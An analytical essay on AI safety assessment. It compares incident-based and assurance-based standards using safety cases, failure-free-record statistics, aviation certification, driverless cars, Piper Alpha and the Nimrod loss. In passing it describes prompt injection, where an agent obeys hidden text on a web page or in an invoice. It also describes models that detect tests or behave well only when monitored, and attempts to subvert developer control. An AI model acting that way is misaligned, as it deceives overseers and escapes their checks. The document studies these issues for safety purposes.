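# Should unverifiable correctness count as failure in AI safety assessments?

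## Passing for lack of harm and failing for lack of evidence

An AI safety assessment is a judgement about whether the risk from an AI system is low enough for people to build, sell or keep using it. Developers assess their own models before release, and outside testers, customers and regulators assess them too. In incident-based evaluation, assessors accept a system unless its record includes an observed harm or failure. Under an assurance-based standard, they accept it only if somebody has given positive evidence of its safety. Both approaches reject a system that has already done serious damage, but they disagree about systems that nobody knows much about.

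Suppose a company sells an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. The agent reads and pays suppliers' invoices. Four hundred firms have used it for nine months, and none has reported a wrongful payment. The company has no account, published or unpublished, of why the agent should be safe. An incident-based evaluator passes the agent and an assurance-based evaluator fails it, though they agree on all the facts.

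For *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Staufer, Feng and colleagues reviewed public documents on 30 widely used agents and wrote to the developers. They found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight agents, no internal safety results for 25, and no information about third-party testing for 23. An assessor who looks only for known incidents or reported concerns could therefore pass 22 agents, while one who requires the developer's own safety results could pass at most five. Twelve of the agents also gave users no monitoring of what the agent did, or only a notice when they reached a usage limit. This makes a lack of reported incidents weaker evidence of safety, because harm could have gone unnoticed.

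### Correctness and safety

A system is correct if it meets its specification, a statement of what it must and must not do. It is safe if its risk is acceptable. A system can have either property without the other. If the specification requires the invoice agent to pay every invoice that matches a purchase order, the agent is correct even when it pays a fraudster who planted a matching order. An agent that prints dates in the wrong format is incorrect but harmless. Engineers still pursue safety mainly through correctness. They list the hazards, turn them into requirements and check that the system meets those requirements.

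Verification fails early for general-purpose language models. David Manheim argues in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* that verification presupposes a requirement the system could fail. A manufacturer rates a metal rod to carry a certain load for a certain time within a certain temperature range, and the rod fails if it bends under those conditions. Language models have no such rating. Their uses are open-ended, people keep finding new kinds of failure, and nobody has written down where the model must not be used. Testers can check for known failures, but there is no agreed standard for passing.

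One reader objected that if the standard for the rod vanished overnight, a car with that rod in it would be exactly as safe as before. Manheim accepted the difference between being safe and being known to be safe, and narrowed his claim to say that if nobody can say in what specific way a system would be unsafe, nobody can claim that it is safe in that way. Another reader objected to calling testing without a standard "meaningless", because evaluators at ARC had tried and failed to make OpenAI's GPT-4 do dangerous things, which is at least some evidence that it is hard. Manheim replied that people who can recognise a dangerous act already have some idea of what unsafe means. He does not dismiss testing, and his *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* names trusting evaluations and ignoring them as the two obvious mistakes. His argument still counts against relying on the invoice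 agent's clean record, since "nobody has convinced me that it will hurt anyone" describes the speaker's beliefs rather than the agent's safety.

Developers publish documents on how their models should behave, and these are the nearest thing to a specification. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own document. Frequent violations by all five were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where models' answers diverged most. The study also found principles in the document that directly conflict, and three leading models used as graders agreed only moderately on whether an answer complied. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), engineers also cannot list every hazard of an AI system before operation, because new capabilities and risks show up only in testing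 that resembles deployment.

Full correctness is therefore out of reach for a general model, so the assessor has to assess risk directly. A partial specification is still possible. For example, "No payment above €5,000 goes out without a person's approval" is a requirement that the invoice agent can fail to meet, and a check outside the language model can enforce it.

### Burden of proof and standard of proof

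The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In incident-based evaluation, whoever suspects danger bears it, while under an assurance-based standard the developer does. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. In court, prosecutors and civil claimants both bear the burden, but they face different standards. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant usually only has to show that the claim is more likely true than false.

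Arguments about AI often confuse the burden of proof with the standard of proof. A common complaint about placing the burden on developers is that nobody can prove a language model safe, so the rule amounts to a ban. That complaint applies to a very high standard of proof. If the judge asked only for good tests and a sound argument, a developer could meet the burden.

How low the risk must be is a separate choice, and proposals vary. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its product code must show that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a yearly chance below 1 in 10 million of an event that kills at least 1,000 people.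 The harms differ, so we can't tell from the two numbers which standard is stricter.

### Refuted, untested, unverifiable, undisclosed

"There is no evidence that it is safe" can describe four quite different situations.

Evidence that contradicts a safety claim refutes it. According to Staufer and colleagues, security researchers found in 2025 that Comet, a browser agent made by Perplexity, could execute malicious text on a web page as a command. This refuted any claim that Comet was immune to such text.

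A claim is untested when somebody could check it but nobody has. For example, the invoice agent may have the same weakness as Comet, but nobody has sent it an invoice with instructions hidden in white type to find out, though the test would take an afternoon.

A claim is unverifiable when no available method could settle it. Safety tests assume that behaviour under test predicts behaviour in use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, points out that this assumption fails if a model can detect a test and change its behaviour. The testing organisation Apollo Research had this problem with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In a statement that gentic.news quotes, Apollo reported no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model's output so often included remarks that the situation looked like a test that Apollo did not expect to learn much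 about its alignment, good or bad, without substantial further work. What counts as unverifiable therefore depends on the methods and access that testers have at the time. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to counter the problem.

A claim is undisclosed when the evidence exists but the judge cannot see it. If the invoice company had run the white-type test and kept the result to itself, its customers could not have told this from the untested case. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None" only where they had confirmed that something was absent, and "None found" where they had found no public information. Publishing results may not be enough, either. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for reporting test results mostly without explaining why those results indicate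 safety.

The developer can fix non-disclosure by publishing and a lack of testing by testing. If the claim is unverifiable, even a willing developer can't produce the evidence by the release date, so a refusal does more to block the release than to motivate the developer.

### Allow, refuse, or allow less

When evidence is missing, a decision-maker can allow the system, refuse it, or allow it with stronger safeguards or for a narrower use. Some products already include such safeguards. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for instance, needs the user's approval before it completes a purchase. Buhl and colleagues expect that developers who cannot argue that a general release is safe may have to argue for the safety of specific applications instead.

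For the invoice agent, the compromise could be that it prepares payments and a clerk releases them. The firm would then no longer need to know what the language model does with hidden instructions, because it could test whether the agent can get round the clerk and whether the clerk reads what comes up for approval. A clerk who approves 300 payments a day may fail the second test.

### What a developer would have to show

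The usual way to meet an assurance-based standard is with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and presume the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing. A safety case for the invoice agent might run as follows.

| Part | What it does | The invoice agent |
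|---|---|---|
| Objectives | State what "safe enough" means | The yearly chance of wrongful payments above €1 million is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Arguments | Break the objective into smaller claims that together imply it | The agent can pay only accounts on an approved list, and only a person can change the list |
| Evidence | Supports the smaller claims | Records of determined attempts to make the agent pay other accounts |
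| Scope | Fixes the conditions under which the case holds | This version of the model, for one year, with the list in place |

A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would invalidate a step if they held. A forged email might persuade the person in charge to change a supplier's bank details, and the approved list would then allow payments to the fraudster. Barrett and colleagues raise doubts about timing in their robot example. They ask how long the company takes to respond once it detects a problem, whether the agent's capabilities grow within the three months the claim covers, and what happens to code already in robots sold to customers.

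A document with all four parts can still rely on a lack of observed problems. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that much of the work on AI safety cases presents a system as safe because the developer found no problems with it at release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". The criticism fits the most common kind of AI safety case, which argues that a model is too weak to cause serious harm and relies on tests that the model failed. But it undervalues testing a little, because a determined search that finds nothing is better evidence than nine months in which nobody searched. Buhl and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners consider them effective.

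*Affirmative safety* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, would make the approach a legal duty for high-risk AI. Regulators would name categories of risk and set a limit for each, and developers would have to show that they stay below it. Its example limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that becomes a major threat to security or democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The paper doesn't say what period these figures cover. A regulator would have to specify one, because a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year is very different from 1 in 100,000 per model.

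The proposal draws on physicist Richard Feynman's comments on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Earlier flights had returned with eroded seals, and Feynman argued that their safe return did not guarantee the next flight would be safe unless engineers completely understood the erosion. Wasil and colleagues therefore ask for evidence about a model's internals and training as well as its behaviour. They imagine two models with identical outputs, one of which follows instructions only when it detects monitoring. Because outputs can't distinguish the models, the developer would have to show that its tools for reading a model's internals can tell them apart. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no research on model internals that could meaningfully strengthen such a case.

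Demands of this kind have since become more specific. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (October 2026), Apollo Research lists four claims that developers must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. They concern subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developer's control: training did not reward it, strong tests suggest no tendency towards it, the model never attempted it when used inside the company, and the developer would detect reasoning that aimed at it. The third claim is useful evidence only if the fourth is true, because a developer that could not detect such reasoning might have missed attempts.

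### The threshold p* = B/L

Any such limit rests on a comparison of benefit and loss. Let B be the benefit of deploying a system, L the loss if it causes the harm in question, and p the probability of that harm. The expected gain from deployment is B − pL, which is positive when p is below the threshold p* = B/L. The rule is to deploy only if p < p*.

Suppose the invoice agent saves its 400 client firms a combined €2 million a year, and the feared harm is a single trick that works on every client at once and costs €200 million. Then p* is 2/200, or 1 in 100 per year. A limit set by a regulator is also a p*. If it follows this rule, a limit of 1 in 100,000 implies a loss 100,000 times as large as the benefit. Such a limit also means that the regulator weighs B against L, instead of the developer, who collects much of B and may bear little of L.

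The rule works well when the evidence places p clearly on one side of the break-even point. The firms should use the agent if every reasonable estimate is below 1 in 1,000, and should not if every one is above 1 in 10. But nobody has tested the agent against hidden instructions, and nine months without a successful attack may only mean that no competent attacker has tried. Suppose reasonable estimates range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20. The expected yearly loss is then between €2,000 and €10 million, against a benefit of €2 million, so the firms can't use the rule to decide.

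One can force a verdict by picking a single number from the range. Someone who spreads belief evenly across the range gets an average of about 2.5% and refuses to deploy the agent, while someone who gives each power of ten equal weight gets about 0.6% and deploys it. Their verdicts differ only because of an assumption that their shared evidence cannot test. In such cases, the burden of proof decides the outcome. Refusal costs €2 million for every year a harmless agent stays out of use, and similar losses are familiar from the regulation of medicines.

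Safeguards can sometimes settle whether to use the agent without anyone learning more about p. If a cap on payments cuts the possible loss to €20 million, and the extra trouble cuts the benefit to €1.5 million, p* rises to 7.5%. The whole range for p is then below the threshold, so the firms can use the agent. This works only if someone can cap the loss. For an engineered epidemic no payment limit exists, p* may be 1 in 100,000 or less, and it would take an enormously long failure-free record to show whether p is above or below it.

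## Flight software and driverless cars: what a failure-free record can show

A short calculation turns a clean record into a limit on the failure rate. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, where a trial may be a task, a mile or an hour of operation. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a long clean run unlikely, so such a run is evidence against a high p. Statisticians usually reject every value of p that would produce the run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they keep satisfies

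(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The rule shows how long a record has to be to meet a threshold p*. If a failure costs 1,000 times what a successful task is worth, p* is 0.001 and the assessor needs about 3,000 tasks without a failure, which many companies could run. The invoice agent's threshold is looser, at 1 in 100 per year, but the agent would need 300 years without the feared event. That event is a trick that works on every client at once, so the 400 firms together provide only one trial a year.

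The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have failed at least once in 95% of such tests. It isn't the probability that the system is safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this probability also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

### The billion-hour target

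Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures, those that prevent a safe flight and landing, to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the life of all aircraft of one type. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts that life at 100 million to 1 billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives a target of roughly one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

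The target isn't excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even if a critical system meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA looked for a way to shorten the test. Software doesn't wear out, and for a given input and internal state it is either right or wrong. It has a failure rate only because its inputs from the aircraft keep changing. They calculated how long testers would wait, on average, for the first failure of a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The average wait was 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with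 10,000 copies.

They then examined two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how much more reliable a program becomes as programmers remove its bugs. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs, but the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

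The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the aircraft follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, three moderately reliable programs make an extremely reliable system. But when the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. Testing also can't establish independence at the level aviation needs. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occurred once in 10 million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, their estimate of the system's failure rate would be more than 300 times too low.

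### Why a clean record gives only an even chance

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an assessor should expect of a program that has just run for t hours without failing. Let λ be its unknown failure rate per hour. An assessor who knows nothing else treats every value of λ as equally plausible. At rate λ, the chance of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, weights each λ by that chance, so the assessor's belief after the test has the density t·e^(−λt). The chance of s more hours without a failure is the average of e^(−λs) under those weights:

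∫ e^(−λs) · t·e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s), with λ running from 0 to infinity

When s equals t, this is one half. After 1,000 clean hours there is an even chance of another 1,000, a 1 in 11 chance of another 10,000, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of another million. An observer who starts from ignorance must see a billion clean hours before there is an even chance of a billion more.

The result depends on how one represents ignorance, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that their choice is rather unrealistic. If an assessor instead gives each power of ten equal weight, as one assessor of the invoice agent did, the calculation gives no usable answer when there have been no failures, unless the assessor also sets a lowest possible failure rate.

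They also asked what an assessor must have believed before testing to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the assessor already gave it a 46% chance before the test, so the 1,000 hours added only four percentage points.

### What aviation relies on instead

Aviation gets most of that confidence from the way engineers develop the software. The current standard, DO-178C, requires evidence of how a team planned, specified, wrote, reviewed and tested the code, and it requires more evidence where a failure would do more damage. For the most critical software, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The standard sets no failure rate for the software to meet. Littlewood and Strigini explain this by citing an earlier edition, which found no way of estimating the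 probability of software errors that was reliable enough for certification.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers first check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard in the system's environment, and only then verify that the design and code meet those requirements. They report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure in verification, and that the accidents came from the requirements. In the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, a control system called MCAS acted on faulty data from a single sensor, a hazard the requirements had not dealt with.

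Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that there is little hard evidence that the recommended practices make software more reliable. Nobody collects figures on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. Users of IEC 61508, a safety standard for industrial control systems, can't agree on what failure rate they can claim by complying with it. A development method's past successes also help less than one might hope. If all n products built with the method have met the extreme reliability target, and the assessor started from ignorance, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. The makers can't confirm that a product has met the target until it has been in service for a very long time.

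Other engineers used the same mathematics to defend the standard. They argued that since nobody can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, regulators were right not to ask for it. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the question of which practices give better assurance is about how often the resulting systems fail, so the two sides can't settle it without probabilities. The accident record favours aviation's practices taken together, but it took decades of flying to build and doesn't show which practices matter.

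A method called conservative Bayesian inference gives both kinds of evidence a defined role. The assessor states only the beliefs that the development evidence can support and fills every gap with the least favourable assumption. Suppose the engineers are 95% confident that the software contains no dangerous fault. If it does contain one, they have no idea how often it causes failures. After n clean hours, the chance of another 10n is

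(0.95 + 0.05·e^(−11λn)) / (0.95 + 0.05·e^(−λn))

This chance never falls below 96%, whatever the value of λ. Starting from ignorance, the same record gave a chance of 1 in 11. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore estimate that, with prior assurance, n hours of testing can support a claim about the next 10n. They combine this with a gradual release. If the small first fleet will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin, and the first year's flights then support the claim for the second.

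The method makes good use of prior confidence but can't create it, and most of that 96% was there before the test began. If the engineers are only 50% confident that the software is free of dangerous faults, the guarantee drops to about 60%. To justify starting at 95%, they still have to answer the critics' question about what good practice is worth.

Designers can also avoid the problem by relying less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needs better protection, its designers have to add separate safety mechanisms.

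### Driverless cars

Driverless cars offer the strongest case for relying on a record, because they cover long distances and human drivers provide a benchmark. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

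That figure assumes that the cars kill nobody. Kalra and Paddock estimated that if the cars do cause some deaths, a developer would need 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet, to have a good chance of showing that they are 20% safer than human drivers. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. They concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release, and recommended pilot studies and rules that change as the data come in.

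Prior confidence can shorten the distance. Zhao and colleagues apply conservative Bayesian inference to cars and suggest that the confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Take assessors who want to be 95% confident that a car is at least as safe as a human driver, and whose prior belief concerns an engineering goal 100 times safer than that. The formula in Zhao and colleagues then gives these distances without a death:

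| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

An assessor with even odds needs almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock found without using any prior belief.

These distances looked out of reach in 2016, when Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It was adding more than 4 million a week (Waymo, 2026), so it must have passed 275 million in early July. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death (about 3, where human drivers would have had about 58). These differences are too large to be due to chance. Carol Flannagan of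 the University of Michigan, whom Waymo quotes, considers the mileage sufficient for direct comparisons of crash rates and finds the consistency across cities reassuring.

We can learn less from the record about the rarest outcomes. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. In early results from Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries or deaths over 5.4 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time, so the zero is weak evidence that Waymo is safer. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and it pools miles from successive software releases, so the good record of older releases could mask a bad new one for a while.

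Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new release is safe enough, and uses the crash data only afterwards, to check that the process works. The first driverless cars had no such record, so somebody had to allow them onto the road on other evidence. Society could accept the risk of collecting the record because a car crash harms a limited number of people, and a company can withdraw its cars after the first bad crashes.

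### Where the assumptions fail for general-purpose models

These calculations assume that the system and its conditions stay the same, that the trials are independent and resemble later use, and that somebody notices every failure. Driverless cars roughly meet these assumptions. A general-purpose AI model can violate all of them. Its developer updates it, strangers attack it, and customers put it to new uses.

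Strictly speaking, an update starts a new record. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it can make the program. The only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the repaired program for a long time. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) mentions newer methods that carry evidence over from the old version, provided the assessor can argue that the change was an improvement. That is easier to argue for a car whose separate safe-stop system hasn't changed than for a language model, where retraining can alter behaviour on any subject.

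A failure-free record in one use does not predict reliability in a new one. The same program can be reliable for one customer and unreliable for another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test it in one environment and predict its reliability in a different one. If a model has written a million harmless office letters, that is almost no evidence of how it will handle a laboratory's questions about viruses. The record is even weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests, because it may behave differently when it is not being tested.

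Independence fails in two ways. First, test questions often resemble each other. If 3,000 questions are really 100 situations in 30 wordings each, they may support an upper bound on the failure rate of 3% rather than 0.1%. Second, people search for prompts that make a model misbehave, whereas pedestrians don't search for the one movement that makes every car crash. Once people find such a prompt, they can use it on every copy of the model, and the failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to how long that search will take. Knight and Leveson's result is also a concern for a developer who uses a second model to monitor the first, since both may miss the same thing.

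Unnoticed failures loosen the bound. If people notice only one failure in ten, 3,000 apparently clean tasks support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, ten times the nominal figure. A crash leaves a damaged car, and American rules require Waymo to report it, whereas bad advice from a chatbot may leave no trace. Missing detail can also mislead. Salako and Muhammad studied records that counted a car's failures but didn't show whether the software had missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They found that even cautious use of such records could lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

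Developers can run millions of tests on a language model, so getting enough trials is often the easiest part. Littlewood and Strigini had seen the same thing in conventional software by 2011. Fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the doubt had shifted to whether people could trust the test set-up and the method for deciding which answers were right.

Conservative Bayesian inference is of limited help here because it needs a well-founded prior. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that systems built on machine learning may not have one, since nobody understands their workings well enough to justify the initial 95%. They prefer to trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can verify in the traditional way. The cap on the invoice agent's payments is one such guard. It stays the same when the developer updates the model, and a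 tester can count every attempt to get past it.

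## Oil platforms and the Nimrod aircraft: what happened when operators had to argue for safety

Aviation authorities tell software developers what kinds of evidence to produce. In several other dangerous industries, British law leaves that choice to the operator, who must work out what could go wrong and argue that the risk is under control. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to the nuclear industry, which adopted safety cases in 1965 after a fire at Windscale. The offshore oil industry followed in the 1990s and the armed forces in 2002.

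### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On 6 July 1988, light liquid fuel leaked and ignited on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. Pipelines from neighbouring platforms ruptured and fed the fire. According to Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster*, 167 people died within two hours and 61 survived. A public inquiry led by the judge William Cullen traced the leak to maintenance on a pump and its safety valve. The Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that Cullen sharply criticised both the operator and the Department of Energy's safety inspectors. He recommended transferring the inspectors' job to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already oversaw large industrial plants on land.

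Cullen also changed what the inspectors would inspect, keeping some fixed rules but adding a duty on each operator to make its own case for safety. British safety law had long relied on specific instructions, which officials wrote after accidents to prevent a repeat. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* notes that such rules could not keep pace with technology. Peter Wilkinson, who helped HSE develop the offshore regime, adds that platforms differ too much for one set of instructions. The US Navy can prescribe rules for its nuclear submarines because it runs a few similar classes of boat, whereas even platforms that look alike usually have unique designs and many different owners.

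The regulations of 1992 required the operator of each installation to submit a safety case to HSE. The safety case had to show that the operator had adequate systems for managing safety, and that it had reduced the risk from major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable, or would do so. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), it was illegal from 30 November 1995 to operate an installation without a safety case that HSE had accepted. The regulations had come into force in May 1993, so operators of existing platforms had two and a half years to comply while they continued to produce oil.

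If a case is inadequate, HSE's assessors send the operator an issue note. A Level 1 note means HSE will not accept the case until the operator resolves the issue, and a Level 2 note means it might not. By the end of March 1995, HSE had sent 13 Level 1 notes and 575 Level 2 notes, and operators had resolved most of them. Some fitted new equipment, and some improved the fire protection of escape routes. Refusal was therefore mostly temporary. The assessors could hold up acceptance over an unanswered question without having to prove that the platform was dangerous.

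Researchers at Aberdeen University, commissioned by HSE, estimated that the industry would spend between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion complying with the regulations by the end of 1995. Managers complained about paperwork, and one company had to write separate cases for installations with the same design.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The phrase "reasonably practicable" comes from compensation claims by injured workers. The Court of Appeal gave it its usual meaning in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, after part of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The burden of proving the disproportion falls on the employer. Engineers abbreviate the resulting standard, "as low as reasonably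 practicable", to ALARP.

Suppose a precaution costs C and lowers the probability of a disaster by Δp, and the disaster would cause a loss L. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the precaution is worth taking if C is below Δp × L. Under ALARP, the operator must take it unless C is far above Δp × L. For example, a fire wall that lasts 20 years and lowers the yearly chance of a disaster with 100 deaths from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 saves one life on average. If the analysts value that life at £2 million, a £3 million wall would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but the operator would probably have to build it under ALARP. The operator could refuse to build a £200 million wall. The law sets no exact ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

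This differs from comparing the whole risk with the threshold p*. The invoice agent's risk could be well below its threshold, and the agent would still fail under ALARP if its maker had left out a payment cap that a programmer could add in an afternoon. ALARP is therefore useful where people can't agree on an acceptable level of risk. But it works only for hazards that somebody has identified. An operator who has overlooked a hazard won't consider precautions against it, and can sincerely report that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

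### How the Nimrod safety case passed

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 had just refuelled in the air over Afghanistan when fire broke out in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach. The aircraft exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, spent two years investigating for the government and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

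He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed from a valve during refuelling, run back along the fuselage and leaked into a bay containing a pipe carrying very hot air. The valve and the pipe were both working as designed. According to the Military Aviation Authority, it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed. XV230 was unsafe because of three design decisions, made around 1969, 1979 and 1989, even though it may have met its specification.

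Regulations of September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft, and work on the Nimrod's had already begun. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reprints the review's executive summary, describes failures at each stage of that work. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases and left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Some hazards were both, including H73, fire from the hot air pipe. For many of the unresolved hazards, BAE only vaguely recommended "further work".

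At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. QinetiQ, the defence company that was supposed to be the independent adviser, sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The Ministry of Defence's project team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge, also signed off. The team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated one of them, H73, "tolerable".

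The whole process took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the passage of the review that the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes. The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists errors of fact in the result:

| Claim in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
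| The hot air pipe was in use only during engine start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the pipes cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some pipes had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and once a fortnight by 2006 |

People who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected these errors, but operators at the aircraft's base didn't know the original safety case existed. The full version could be opened only from one computer terminal at a BAE site.

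### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave concluded that the people involved were so careless because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", as it had flown successfully for 30 years. Formally, the Nimrod was subject to an assurance-based standard, but the people applying it had already judged the aircraft safe on its record and thought they were documenting something they knew.

They trusted the record too much. The fleet had lost aircraft before, one of them to a fire that the crew couldn't put out, although those accidents had other causes. It had received its permanent refuelling equipment only around 1989, so the first 20 years of flying were little help in judging the risk of a fire that starts with refuelling. The fleet had also been used more heavily since the late 1990s, and the aircraft were ageing. Even a spotless record would have supported only a modest claim. If 20 aircraft each fly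 500 hours a year for 30 years without a fatal fire, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one fire per 100,000 hours, which is one every ten years for a fleet flying 10,000 hours a year.

In November 2004, four months before work on the safety case ended, a hot air duct burst in another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". In a speech thirty years after Piper Alpha, Cullen remarked on how often signs of danger had preceded major accidents.

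Somebody could have obtained most of the missing evidence. Nobody had properly assessed H73, so the claim that its risk was tolerable was untested. Leaks in service had already shown that the estimate for fuel couplings was wrong. The customer, at least, had not been told how many hazards remained open. Haddon-Cave concluded that proper care would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. The Nimrod is therefore an easy case for a strict rule. If an open hazard of this severity had counted as a failure, the ministry would have faced some engineering work and perhaps a period of restricted flying. The Nimrod is a poor guide to cases in which no amount of diligence would produce the evidence.

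A strict rule for open hazards would also have missed some of the errors. A reviewer who trusted the documents would have counted the non-existent fire suppression system as evidence of safety, and only someone who looked at the aircraft could have discovered that it was missing.

The ministry also lacked an equivalent of HSE. An offshore operator must satisfy an outside body that can keep its platform shut, whereas the Nimrod project team both supported the aircraft in service and decided whether its safety case was good enough. Haddon-Cave recommended an independent airworthiness authority, and the ministry set one up. But he did not think every outstanding repair should ground a fleet. When the coroner recommended grounding the Nimrods until the ministry had made certain repairs, Haddon-Cave replied that the coroner had misunderstood ALARP.

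### Leveson's criticism and the replies

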